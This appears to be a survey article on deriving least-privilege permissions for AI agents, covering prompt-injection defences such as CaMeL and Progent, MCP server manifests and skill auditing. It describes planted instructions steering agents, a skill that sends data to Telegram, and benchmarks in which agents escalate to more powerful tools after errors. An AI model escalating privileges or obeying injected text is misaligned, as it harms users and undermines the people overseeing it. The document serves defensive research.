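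On average, a system call in Redis or Nginx could run only about 0.5–0.6% of the kernel's instructions without going through these checks. Abubakar and colleagues describe this as exposing 181 times less code than an ordinary kernel. That figure excludes code that can still run under the checks, which makes up more than half of the kernel.

Abubakar and colleagues also counted gadgets, short pieces of existing code that attackers can string together. SHARD reduced the average number available from about 339,000 to about 2,000. But they caution that this count is not a comprehensive measure, because a few gadgets can be enough for a serious attack.

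For a more direct test, Abubakar and colleagues paired 10 kernel vulnerabilities with five payloads, the harmful steps that follow a successful exploit. By their analysis, SHARD would prevent 45 of the 50 combinations. It makes five of the vulnerabilities unreachable and blocks four of the payloads for the other five. The remaining payload relies on a function that every system call may need, so it could work with any of the five reachable vulnerabilities. Because an attacker would choose a combination that works, the 90% success rate is not the chance of stopping an attacker. The researchers actually attempted six attacks, all with the same payload, and SHARD stopped them all.

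SHARD slowed Redis by 3–10% and Nginx by 10–36%, far more than a seccomp filter usually does. It also needs a specially compiled kernel running in a virtual machine. The slowdown depends on how closely the test runs match later use. When Abubakar and colleagues ran Nginx with a profile recorded from Redis, the slowdown reached 89% because the server kept entering code that SHARD had to check. A coding agent that runs different programs for every task would be hard to profile in advance.

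## Whether an agent's task can be analysed like a program

Sysfilter can list a program's system calls before the program starts because the code the program might run already exists. DeMarinis and colleagues call the list complete, provided the program isn't malicious. An analysis of an agent's task could offer a similar guarantee only if four assumptions also held for agents.

| Assumption | Why it usually holds for a program |
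|---|---|
| Something that exists before the run contains every possible behaviour | The program's file and its libraries contain the code it can run |
| Actions come from a known list and keep their meanings | The kernel offers a fixed set of numbered system calls |
| The permissions needed do not depend on the choice between workable plans | The developer chose the plan when writing the program |
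| In normal operation, input cannot add new behaviour | Input decides which branch runs, but an attacker needs a bug to add code |

Programs that load plug-ins or run scripts already strain these assumptions, and agents strain them much more.

### Control flow that does not exist yet

A program's control flow is the order in which its steps can run, including any branches and loops. Zhou and Zhang point out that in a conventional system, the code determines which functions can call which others, and the decision logic is separate from untrusted data. An agent creates its control flow as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside data.

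In the leap-year example, one can't tell from the developer's request whether the repair will need a new library. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results, so its plan is often incomplete when the user grants it permissions. They link this to the older software engineering problem that people often can't fully describe what they want from a system before it starts interacting with its surroundings.

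The agent's runtime and tool list exist before the run. Analyzing the runtime reveals little, because the same loop handles every task. The tool list does set a limit, because the runtime carries out only calls to listed tools. A policy that allowed all of these tools with any arguments would be sound, but it would be the same for every task and would remove nothing the agent could already do. The missing control flow therefore affects how tight a policy can be more than whether it can be sound.

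### The shell as an interpreter

A list of tools is most useful when a tool's name and arguments reveal what a call will do. A tool that only reads a calendar nearly meets this condition, but a shell runs whatever commands it is given, much like the interpreter of a programming language.

Security researchers have studied this problem in PHP, the language behind about three-quarters of websites. Lei and Shue explain in *Making (Only) the Right Calls* that a basic seccomp filter must allow every system call that the PHP engine or its extensions can reach. These include calls that start other programs, because PHP has a function for running shell commands.

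Rules about arguments are even harder to derive. In *System Call Argument Filtering for Interpreted Languages*, Maquelin (2022) tried to do so by analyzing the PHP interpreter. Static analysis could restrict less than 10% of system-call arguments, and the resulting filters interfered with normal use. Recording test runs produced restrictions for about 40%.

A better approach is to analyze each script as well as the interpreter. *Saphire* (Bulekov, Jahanshahi and Egele, 2021) derived a separate system-call list for each PHP program. In tests on 21 web applications and plug-ins with known vulnerabilities, filters based on these lists stopped attacks that try to run an intruder's code and blocked no legitimate traffic.

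Lei and Shue first analyze the compiled PHP engine to find the system calls behind each built-in function, then search an application's scripts for the built-in functions it uses. From the results they build an automaton for each script, with a separate list of permitted calls for each stage of execution.

Even this may miss something a script needs, because a PHP script can choose the name of a function while it runs. Lei and Shue use recorded runs to fill such gaps. *Minimalist* presents a tool for removing unused code from PHP applications and acknowledges that the tool cannot guarantee a sound call graph for such a dynamic language.

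Unlike a website's scripts, which exist before anyone visits, an agent's shell commands don't exist until the model writes them, so any similar analysis has to happen during the run, one command at a time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, proposes a rule for agents that ask the user before running unlisted commands. The runtime may skip asking only if it can parse every character exactly as the shell would.

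Refusing dangerous commands requires a broad reading that catches anything suspicious, and a single reading cannot be both broad and exact. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore describes a design that uses one of each. This design leads to more approval requests for odd but harmless commands, and the paper's own software does not yet satisfy the two-reading rule. Some commands also run more than their text shows, for example by passing code to another interpreter or using a settings file that names another program.

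Narrower tools avoid much of this difficulty, but their behaviour can also change. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments. A policy written for the old version would then permit a disclosure that nobody approved.

### Plans that need different permissions

Even if every tool had a clear and stable meaning, the permissions an agent needs would still depend on its plan, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the report. The developer of a conventional program chooses the plan before the program runs, whereas an agent chooses its plan during the run and often picks one that needs more permissions than the task requires.

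*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, published in June 2026, measured this with a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios called ToolPrivBench. In one scenario, an employee has a new manager and the agent must update the company's records. It could use the ordinary personnel system or edit the database directly, bypassing the usual checks. Every scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and each of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and human reviewers checked this.

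The ordinary tools could fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a more powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Analysing the task alone could not predict these choices, because they depended on the model and on errors unrelated to permissions.

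General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of such choices to 27.0%.

An approach that takes less work is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They labelled each tool as able to read, write or administer, and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format, showing typical response times, produced no reduction on any model.

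Much of the improvement came from agents only delaying their use of powerful tools. With the labels, they more often tried all three ordinary tools once before turning to a powerful one. The benchmark does not count using a powerful tool at that point as over-privileged, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest reduction, illustrate this.

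| Added to the prompt | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The instruction was to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level, which probably explains why it prevented more escalation than the labels did. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforcement but not replace it.

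The exact percentages deserve caution because the tools and errors were simulated and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Results for some models also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but only 12.9% in the follow-up.

If a policy withheld the powerful tools, every task in the benchmark would still be possible, but some agents would leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool in the follow-up, yet without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of scenarios. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping may be safe, but it means that whether a set of permissions is sufficient depends on the agent as well as the task.

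### Data that decides what happens next

When a visitor asks a web server for a missing page, the request selects a branch that the server's developers wrote for that case. But a sentence in a file can lead an agent to take an entirely new action, even when the code that runs the agent has no bugs.

Many tasks depend on such data, so cutting the agent off from it isn't a solution. In the rent example from AgentDojo, the user never states the new rent. The scheduled payment is 1,100, and the landlord's notice says the rent will rise by 100. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the agent cannot finish the task without reading a file that an attacker may control. The file legitimately determines the amount of the rent payment, but it should not affect who receives the user's other payments.

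Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its permissions from information that would extend them. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner organization's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. But if a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, someone with the right authority would have to approve him as an additional recipient.

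Data can affect security even when its form is restricted. If a source may answer only yes or no to whether a draft can leave the organization, its answer still determines whether confidential information gets out. Users can, however, authorize some adaptation in advance, for example by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within a limited set of actions.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

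In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, a model writes the whole plan as code before the agent reads any untrusted data, which keeps that data from adding actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or an email address, but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

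Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3 pm, and Bob's email address appears in a team's messages. The plan has three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model find the address, and send Bob a message. An attacker who plants an instruction in the team's messages can't add a fourth step, because the plan already exists.

The planted text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop the message to the attacker, but it would also stop a message to Bob's real address, since that address came from the same untrusted messages.

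Untrusted data can still select one of the plan's existing branches, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls branch steering. That paper extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents. Each agent's plan depends only on trusted inputs, so the combined plan does too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models the same design mathematically. In the model, changing data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

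CaMeL thus restores the ability to analyse an agent's task before the run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns CaMeL's plan into a finite-state machine, a model with a limited number of states and possible moves between them. A program called a model checker then tests every path through it against a set of rules, which might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, for example. If any path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model can repair the plan before any tool runs.

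CaMeLoT over-approximates, as sysfilter does. It assumes that a loop could stop after any number of repetitions, and it treats a value as untrusted if it cannot determine the value's source in advance. As a result, it may reject safe plans. It fully covers 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

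CaMeLoT checks a plan against rules but does not compute the smallest set of permissions for a task. If the privileged model chooses a more powerful tool than necessary, an analysis of its plan would still list that tool as required. Sharma and colleagues measured the excess permissions of several defences, including CaMeL.

### What a fixed plan costs

Writing the plan first makes it harder to finish ordinary work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 as intended. In 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system, and they expect stronger models to improve this. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks. These failures result more directly from the security rules, because there was no attack to stop.

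The restricted language also limits what a plan can express. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's plans cannot define their own functions or use recursion, in which a function calls itself. Allowing both while still establishing guarantees before the run would require an analysis whose running time can grow exponentially with program size. The paper instead has agents write in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can check which resources each piece of code may use. Agents can then define their own functions, including recursive ones.

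*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is too permissive, because features such as variables without fixed types and errors that redirect the program make static analysis difficult. It recommends a language designed for security. Nikolaou and colleagues are more positive about the existing Python subset, partly because it excludes open-ended loops, which would complicate their analysis.

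Coding agents rely on such loops when they edit code and rerun the tests until the tests pass. If the repository in the leap-year example counts as untrusted, CaMeL's privileged model has to plan the repair without reading the code. It could write one branch for a faulty date function and another for an outdated library, but it might not foresee the actual cause. If the developer lets it read the repository first, an instruction planted there could shape the plan.

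The plan would also need a step that runs the tests or some other shell command. CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box, so its analysis could show when the agent would use the shell but not what the command would do.

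## Deriving permissions from the code of tools and skills

An agent's task has no code to analyse in advance, but most of the tools the agent might use do. Researchers can analyse each tool, work out which files, network connections and other resources it uses, and block everything else. This is the closest counterpart to computing a filter from a program's code. The resulting policy is based on the tool rather than the task, so a calendar tool that can read and delete events keeps both permissions even if the user only wants to know tomorrow's appointments. But nobody has to predict what the model will do, and the same policy works for every task that uses the tool.

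Developers write most MCP servers in JavaScript or Python, so a system-call filter computed from the compiled interpreter would be almost the same for all of them. Researchers have instead analyzed the servers' source code to find permissions broader than individual system calls, much as others did earlier for Android apps.

### The Android precedent

Android apps reach protected resources, such as the camera and the contact list, by calling operating system functions. In 2011, developers had to declare which permissions an app needed, and users had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined whether developers requested more permissions than their apps used.

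Felt and colleagues first needed a map showing which permissions each Android function requires. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 functions, and tests contradicted six of those entries. The researchers modified Android to record every permission check, then ran largely automated tests on its functions. The tests covered 85% of the functions and found 1,259 that check permissions.

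Their tool, Stowaway, lists the Android functions that an app's compiled code calls and looks up the permissions they require in the map. If the code does not show whether the app reads or changes a database, Stowaway treats both as possible. It marks any permission that the app requests but does not appear to need as excess. About one-third of 940 apps had excess permissions. More than half of those apps had only one, and 6% had more than four.

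Felt and colleagues checked 18 of the flagged apps by hand. Stowaway had classed 42 of their permissions as unnecessary and was wrong about three. Two of the errors involved apps that ran shell commands, which the map did not cover. Stowaway also had trouble analyzing apps that choose a function's name while running, as PHP scripts can.

*PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) built the map with a method closer to sysfilter's. It creates a call graph of Android's own code, then works backwards from each permission check to find every function that can reach it. It links a function to a permission if any use of the function might require that permission. For the same version of Android, it found 17,218 such links.

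The larger map made little difference to the results for real apps, because most of the new links involved undocumented functions that apps rarely use. Of 1,260 apps, 543 had excess permissions according to PScout's map and 564 according to Stowaway's. Au and colleagues also ran the 543 apps with only the permissions on PScout's lists, and none produced a permission error. This is good but incomplete evidence that the lists were sufficient, because the automated tests covered more than 70% of the controls and function calls in only about half of the apps.

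Both tools relied on two features of Android that the Model Context Protocol lacks: a fixed list of permissions and identifiable places in the code where Android checks them.

### A manifest for each MCP server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's approach to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest file that lists the capabilities it needs, and the server runs in a container that withholds all others.

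To create a standard vocabulary of capabilities, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from research papers and matched each to Android permissions. They removed permissions that apply only to phones, merged similar ones and added some that desktop programs need, which resulted in 18 capabilities.

| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read; write; delete |
| System | Read environment variables; set them; run commands; list, stop or interact with processes |
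| Network | Make connections; accept connections; use Bluetooth |
| Devices | Use the camera; the microphone; the speaker; capture the screen |
| Other | Find the location; show notifications; read the clipboard; write to it |

Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often contain passwords or access keys.

GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, a list of capabilities with a reason for each. It writes five drafts because its answers vary. The larger GPT-5 then merges the drafts into one manifest and can check them against the code. Ordinary software rejects drafts that omit a reason or include a capability outside the vocabulary. Merging seems mainly to remove excess capabilities, since the drafts of manifests that developers later accepted typically listed the same capabilities as the final version or more.

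A manifest names only kinds of access, such as reading files, and the user supplies the details when an agent starts the server. For example, an agent documenting a software project might use one server for files and another for web pages. The user can let the file server read the project's code but write only to its README, and let the web server contact only the site that documents a library. If the agent requests a kind of access that is not in the manifest, the framework stops the run.

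Developers can put fixed details in the manifest, such as the address of the only service a server contacts. For each run, users must approve details that change, such as the project folder. Much of the policy's tightness therefore comes from choices by developers and users, not from code analysis.

To enforce the policy, the framework runs each server in its own Docker container, which holds only the approved folders and environment variables. A firewall blocks connections to any host that the policy doesn't approve. The container adds a few tenths of a second to server startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. Bühler and colleagues implemented detailed controls only for files, environment variables and the network, the resources servers use most.

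In tests on 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections, the containers stopped the attacks on eight servers and some of those on a ninth. The attacks on the other five either stayed within the permissions granted or did not involve system resources. One attack altered the details of a transaction the agent was allowed to make.

For four of the 14 servers, the manifest came from a harmless version of the same server. A manifest generated from malicious code might list the access the attack needs as a legitimate requirement. Like sysfilter, this method must assume that the code it analyses is not malicious.

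### How accurate the generated manifests are

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers make network connections, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write files.

The manifests are 80.9% accurate, according to the paper's abstract. This figure comes from a survey in which the researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 of the 296 servers and asked whether anything was wrong or missing.

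| Developers' response | Number of servers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted the manifest | 17 |
| Still discussing it | 4 |
| Rejected it as inaccurate | 4 |

The 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances divided by the 21 definite answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 95%, even if the developers who replied were typical. None of them reported a missing capability, which the paper counts as 100% recall. But many acceptances were only a few words long, so it is unclear how carefully the developers checked.

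One developer objected that a server had permission to read files although it only contacted online services. Another wanted access limited to specific environment variables, but the framework leaves that choice until the server starts.

Comparing the generated manifests with ones written by people gives better evidence. Two of the researchers each spent eight hours writing manifests for 24 servers. The generated manifests were identical to theirs for 28 of the 48 servers, differed by one capability for 14, and differed by two to four for the other six. The models omitted 23 capabilities the researchers had listed and added six they had not.

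The paper also reports this result as 96.5% accuracy, meaning that the two sets of manifests agreed on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needed a capability. Most servers need only a few capabilities, so even an empty manifest would probably score about 80%. The paper's recall of 0.96 is inconsistent with its own counts. With 23 omissions, that recall would mean the 48 servers needed about 575 capabilities, or 12 each, several times more than a typical manifest lists.

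Omissions were almost four times as common as additions. A system meant to keep servers working should instead err towards additions, since each omission could disable a tool. The accuracy checks all compared lists of capabilities, and none tested whether every tool still worked when the servers ran with their generated manifests.

A language model that reads code also cannot guarantee that its manifest includes everything a server needs, even under assumptions comparable to sysfilter's, and an incomplete manifest looks just like a complete one. Drafting five versions helps with random errors but not with mistakes the model makes every time. The generator ignores dependency files to save space, so it may miss access that occurs only inside a library.

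Bühler and colleagues therefore intend the manifest as a first draft for the server's developer to correct. A mistake in the manifest can make the limits too tight or too loose, but the container enforces them whatever the agent's model later does.

### Auditing with fixed rules and test runs

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that searches Python code and tool descriptions for signs of file access, network connections or shell commands. The search uses fixed rules, which give the same answer every time, unlike a language model. The tool can also run a server in a container, send it test inputs and record what the server does.

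Of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the search flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it does not yet support. The test runs flagged all nine, but five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having different flaws. The monitor may have picked up activity common to all of them, such as starting the server. The experiment included no harmless servers, so it cannot show how often the test runs raise false alarms.

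Even a perfect audit of this kind would show what a server can do but not what it needs to do. If mcp-sec-audit finds that a server can write files, it recommends general precautions, such as limiting the server to the folders it needs, but someone still has to decide which folders those are.

### A file scope for each tool

MCP-FSD tries to infer which files each tool should be able to reach. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, describe how it combines four types of evidence:

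- the folder and settings with which the server starts
- the tool's parameters that contain file paths
- the tool's description
- the file paths in the server's code

A language model drafts a scope from the first three. MCP-FSD then adds files the code needs to run, such as libraries, and separates read-only access from write access. For a tool that adds files to a Git repository, the scope allows the tool to write to that repository and read the software it depends on.

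To test a scope, MCP-FSD places a file with fake credentials outside it and runs the tool three times. In the first run, without restrictions, an improper request must expose the file. With the scope enforced, a normal request must then succeed and the improper one must fail. These last two runs test sufficiency and tightness, respectively, but only for one normal operation and one forbidden file.

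The researchers catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and classified 4,806 that they could examine more closely. Of these, 787 (16.4%) appeared to have file access although their main purpose did not involve files. This is only a rough warning sign, because a server may have good reasons to save notes or settings. The three-run test confirmed 150 cases in which a tool could exceed its inferred scope. The researchers reported 13 findings to developers, including two in Anthropic's Git server that have since been fixed.

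They did not measure how accurate the inferred scopes were. MCP-FSD may flag legitimate access as a flaw if a scope is too narrow, or miss a real flaw if it is too broad. Taking paths from the code also risks circular reasoning, because the scope could include a file that the code should never read but whose path appears in it.

Per-tool scopes are more precise than AgentBound's per-server manifests. But tools on the same server often share one process, and a container around that process has to allow all the access that any of them needs. The researchers suggest that servers publish a file scope with each tool's description, so that users can review it and the host application can enforce it.

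### Tying a skill's actions to a task

Many agents also use skills, packages of written instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a public skill that records how long its user spends on focused work. When the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill only needs to read its local records, but its instructions also tell the agent to collect details about the computer and send them, with the report, to someone on Telegram.

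Sending a report isn't always excessive, since another user might ask for exactly that. SkillScope therefore judges each action in relation to a request. An action is over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it:

over-privileged(*action*, *request*) = not authorised(*action*, *request*) **or** unnecessary(*action*, *request*)

SkillScope combines a skill's instructions and scripts into a graph of actions and the conditions and data that connect them. A language model sets aside the actions that clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. For each remaining action, SkillScope finds the paths that lead to it and writes user requests that should trigger them. It then runs each request with and without the action, much as *Aletheia* does with permissions. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the run without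 the action still completed the task.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope detected 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. Among 68,312 public skills, it classified 6,590, or 9.6%, as over-privileged. Only 1,498 of those had over-privileged actions in their scripts. An analysis limited to code would have missed the rest, more than three-quarters, because the problem was in their written instructions.

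SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an over-privileged action happens only when a request calls for it. In tests on 95 skills, this reduced the cases in which an over-privileged action occurred from 472 to 54. The agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with only 144 when Wu and colleagues deleted the actions instead. A single list of permissions for the whole skill would likewise allow either too much for some tasks or too little for others.

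The perfect completion rate may not hold for new requests, since the 249 tasks appear to be the ones SkillScope used to write its conditions. Enforcement is also weaker than in AgentBound, because the conditions are part of the skill's instructions and work only if the model interprets and follows them correctly. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the 54 remaining cases to agents overlooking a condition among other text. Prompt injection might also cause a model to treat an unmet condition as met, whereas it cannot change a container's firewall.

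### Risks from combinations of tools

Examining tools one at a time can miss what they make possible together, as with editing and running the test files in the leap-year example. A call graph does not show this link, because neither tool calls the other and the agent links them only during the run, by using one after the other.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a system that looks for such links between tools on the same server. It identifies what data each tool receives and what the tool can affect. A language model then judges, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first could produce something that the second uses, such as a file or a saved setting. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so one with 22 tools has 462.

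Ordinary software joins the likely links into chains of up to four tools. It keeps only chains that can start with untrusted input and end with a sensitive action, such as running a command.

Zha and colleagues applied SCAN-MCP to 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools. The reports are unconfirmed, so they do not show how common real flaws are.

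The researchers checked the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 about chains and 105 of the 130 about single tools. When they tried only the last tool in each confirmed chain, the harmful effect never occurred. Three existing scanners that examine tools separately missed all 19 chains, as did a version of SCAN-MCP that skipped comparing pairs.

However, the 19 chains came from only nine servers, so they are a small basis for judging the rest. Servers with at least 50 tools accounted for 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. SCAN-MCP may be less reliable on such servers, where it has many more pairs to judge.

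These results show a limit of deriving permissions tool by tool. Tools that each have only the permissions they need can still be dangerous in combination. Removing any of those permissions would stop a tool from working, so a policy would instead have to control which tools an agent can use together or what data can pass between them.

SCAN-MCP does not look for chains that cross between servers, but the same problem can arise there. In the documentation example from Bühler and colleagues, the file server has no network access and the web server has no access to the project's files, yet the agent can copy text from one to the other. The user limits where that text can go by permitting only one website. The generated manifest alone would not limit this, because it grants the web server network access without naming a destination.

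## Deriving permissions from the task description

Because a policy derived from a tool's code is the same for every task, other researchers start from the user's request. In most of their systems, a language model reads the request and writes a policy for that task, and ordinary software then checks the agent's actions against it. The request is a fairly safe starting point because the user wrote it, and the model can read it before the agent opens any files or messages that an attacker may have altered. But users usually state a goal without listing the steps, so the model has to predict which permissions those steps will need.

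### Inferring file permissions from an instruction

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, published in May 2026, tests how well models predict which permissions a task needs. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, a model receives the instruction and the terminal environment and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute.

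AuthBench includes a human-reviewed list of correct permissions for each task. It also includes programs that check whether the agent completed the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeded. These programs can show that a policy works even if it differs from the reviewed list.

Leading models often left out permissions that the task's steps required while also granting access to files that were sensitive or that the agent never used, much like the sample policy for the leap-year test. Because the models made both errors at once, a developer couldn't correct for them by simply loosening or tightening every policy, as would be possible with a model that was only too cautious or only too generous.

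Giving the models more time to reason did not fix this. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently, so some produced broad, exposed policies and others produced tight policies that broke easily.

The researchers blame having the model find all the necessary permissions and reject all the unnecessary ones in a single answer. They split the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and drafts a policy meant to cover everything the agent might need. It then reviews each entry, checking whether the task gives a reason for it and how sensitive the file is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it made attacks less successful for every model evaluated.

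Sysfilter also collects first and prunes afterwards, but it prunes by fixed rules. The model's review depends on judgement and could remove a permission that the task needs.

### Progent's rules and updates

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses rules that apply to tool calls rather than files. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum number, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. One rule might let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When Progent blocks a call, the agent by default receives an error message with the reason and can try something else.

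A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. That policy is often too narrow for the agent to finish the job. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, which requires three more tools.

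Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy after a tool call. The model first decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the policy may need to change. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker could influence this second step by planting an instruction in the result, so Progent compares the new policy with the current one before applying it.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

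*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion otherwise. To find out which it is, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. If there are none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If there are any, the change needs approval. Replacing permission to message Alice with permission to message Bob counts as an expansion, even though the policy is no larger.

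Under Progent, an agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals, as they do under seccomp filters. Unlike those filters, Progent lets permissions grow again if the approver agrees. Users can configure it to reject all expansions, accept them all, accept them only for certain tools, or require a person's decision each time.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

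In these tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check blocked nothing, so the low attack rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not how much the guarantee adds. Even the first policy, without any updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so expansion reviews would be fairly rare.

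The researchers supplemented the model's AgentDojo policies with a general rule that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so the model didn't have to predict what the agent would need to look up. A low attack rate doesn't prove that a policy is minimal, because an excess permission affects the result only if one of the benchmark's attacks uses it.

### The failing test under Progent

Suppose a developer uses Progent with the agent that has to repair the leap-year test. The agent has tools for reading files, editing files and running shell commands. The policy writer receives the developer's request and a list of these three tools, but not the code, so it can't determine which file contains the error.

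If the task is to fix a date function, Progent could start with a narrow policy that lets the agent read the repository and run the test command. The agent runs the tests, and the output shows which file contains the function. The model then proposes a rule that allows edits to that file. The solver finds that the new rule would allow a call the old policy would have refused, so Progent asks the developer, who approves the change. The agent corrects the function and runs the tests again.

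The first policy could instead allow edits anywhere in the repository. After the test run, the model would limit edits to the file with the date function, and Progent would apply the narrower policy without asking for approval. This avoids interrupting the developer, but until the policy narrows, an instruction planted in the repository could lead the agent to change any file there, including the test.

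If the cause is an outdated library, the agent needs permission to run an installation command, which is an expansion under either policy. A planted instruction to install a malicious package would produce the same kind of request. The solver can show that both changes add permissions but not which of them the task needs, so the developer has to decide.

Progent also checks only the command that the agent submits, so it can't control what code the tests run once the policy allows them.

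### Choosing permissions that cover a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) makes the final choice of permissions with an optimization program instead of a model. It works with online services such as Gmail and Slack, which usually grant access through the OAuth standard. Under OAuth, a user approves one or more scopes, and each scope permits a fixed set of operations.

MiniScope takes the list of operations under each scope from the service's documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it permits all the same operations and more. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events permits fewer operations than the one for reading public events, even though its name sounds broader.

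The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. Several scopes can permit the same operation, as is the case for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations, so choosing the smallest scope for each operation separately may not give the smallest total.

Suppose a plan has two operations. One scope permits the first operation and two others, and a different scope permits the second operation and three others, with no overlap. A broader scope permits both operations and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately would grant 3 + 4 = 7 operations, but the broader scope grants only 5.

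MiniScope finds the best combination with integer linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. For each scope *v*, the variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it does not. The program minimizes

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

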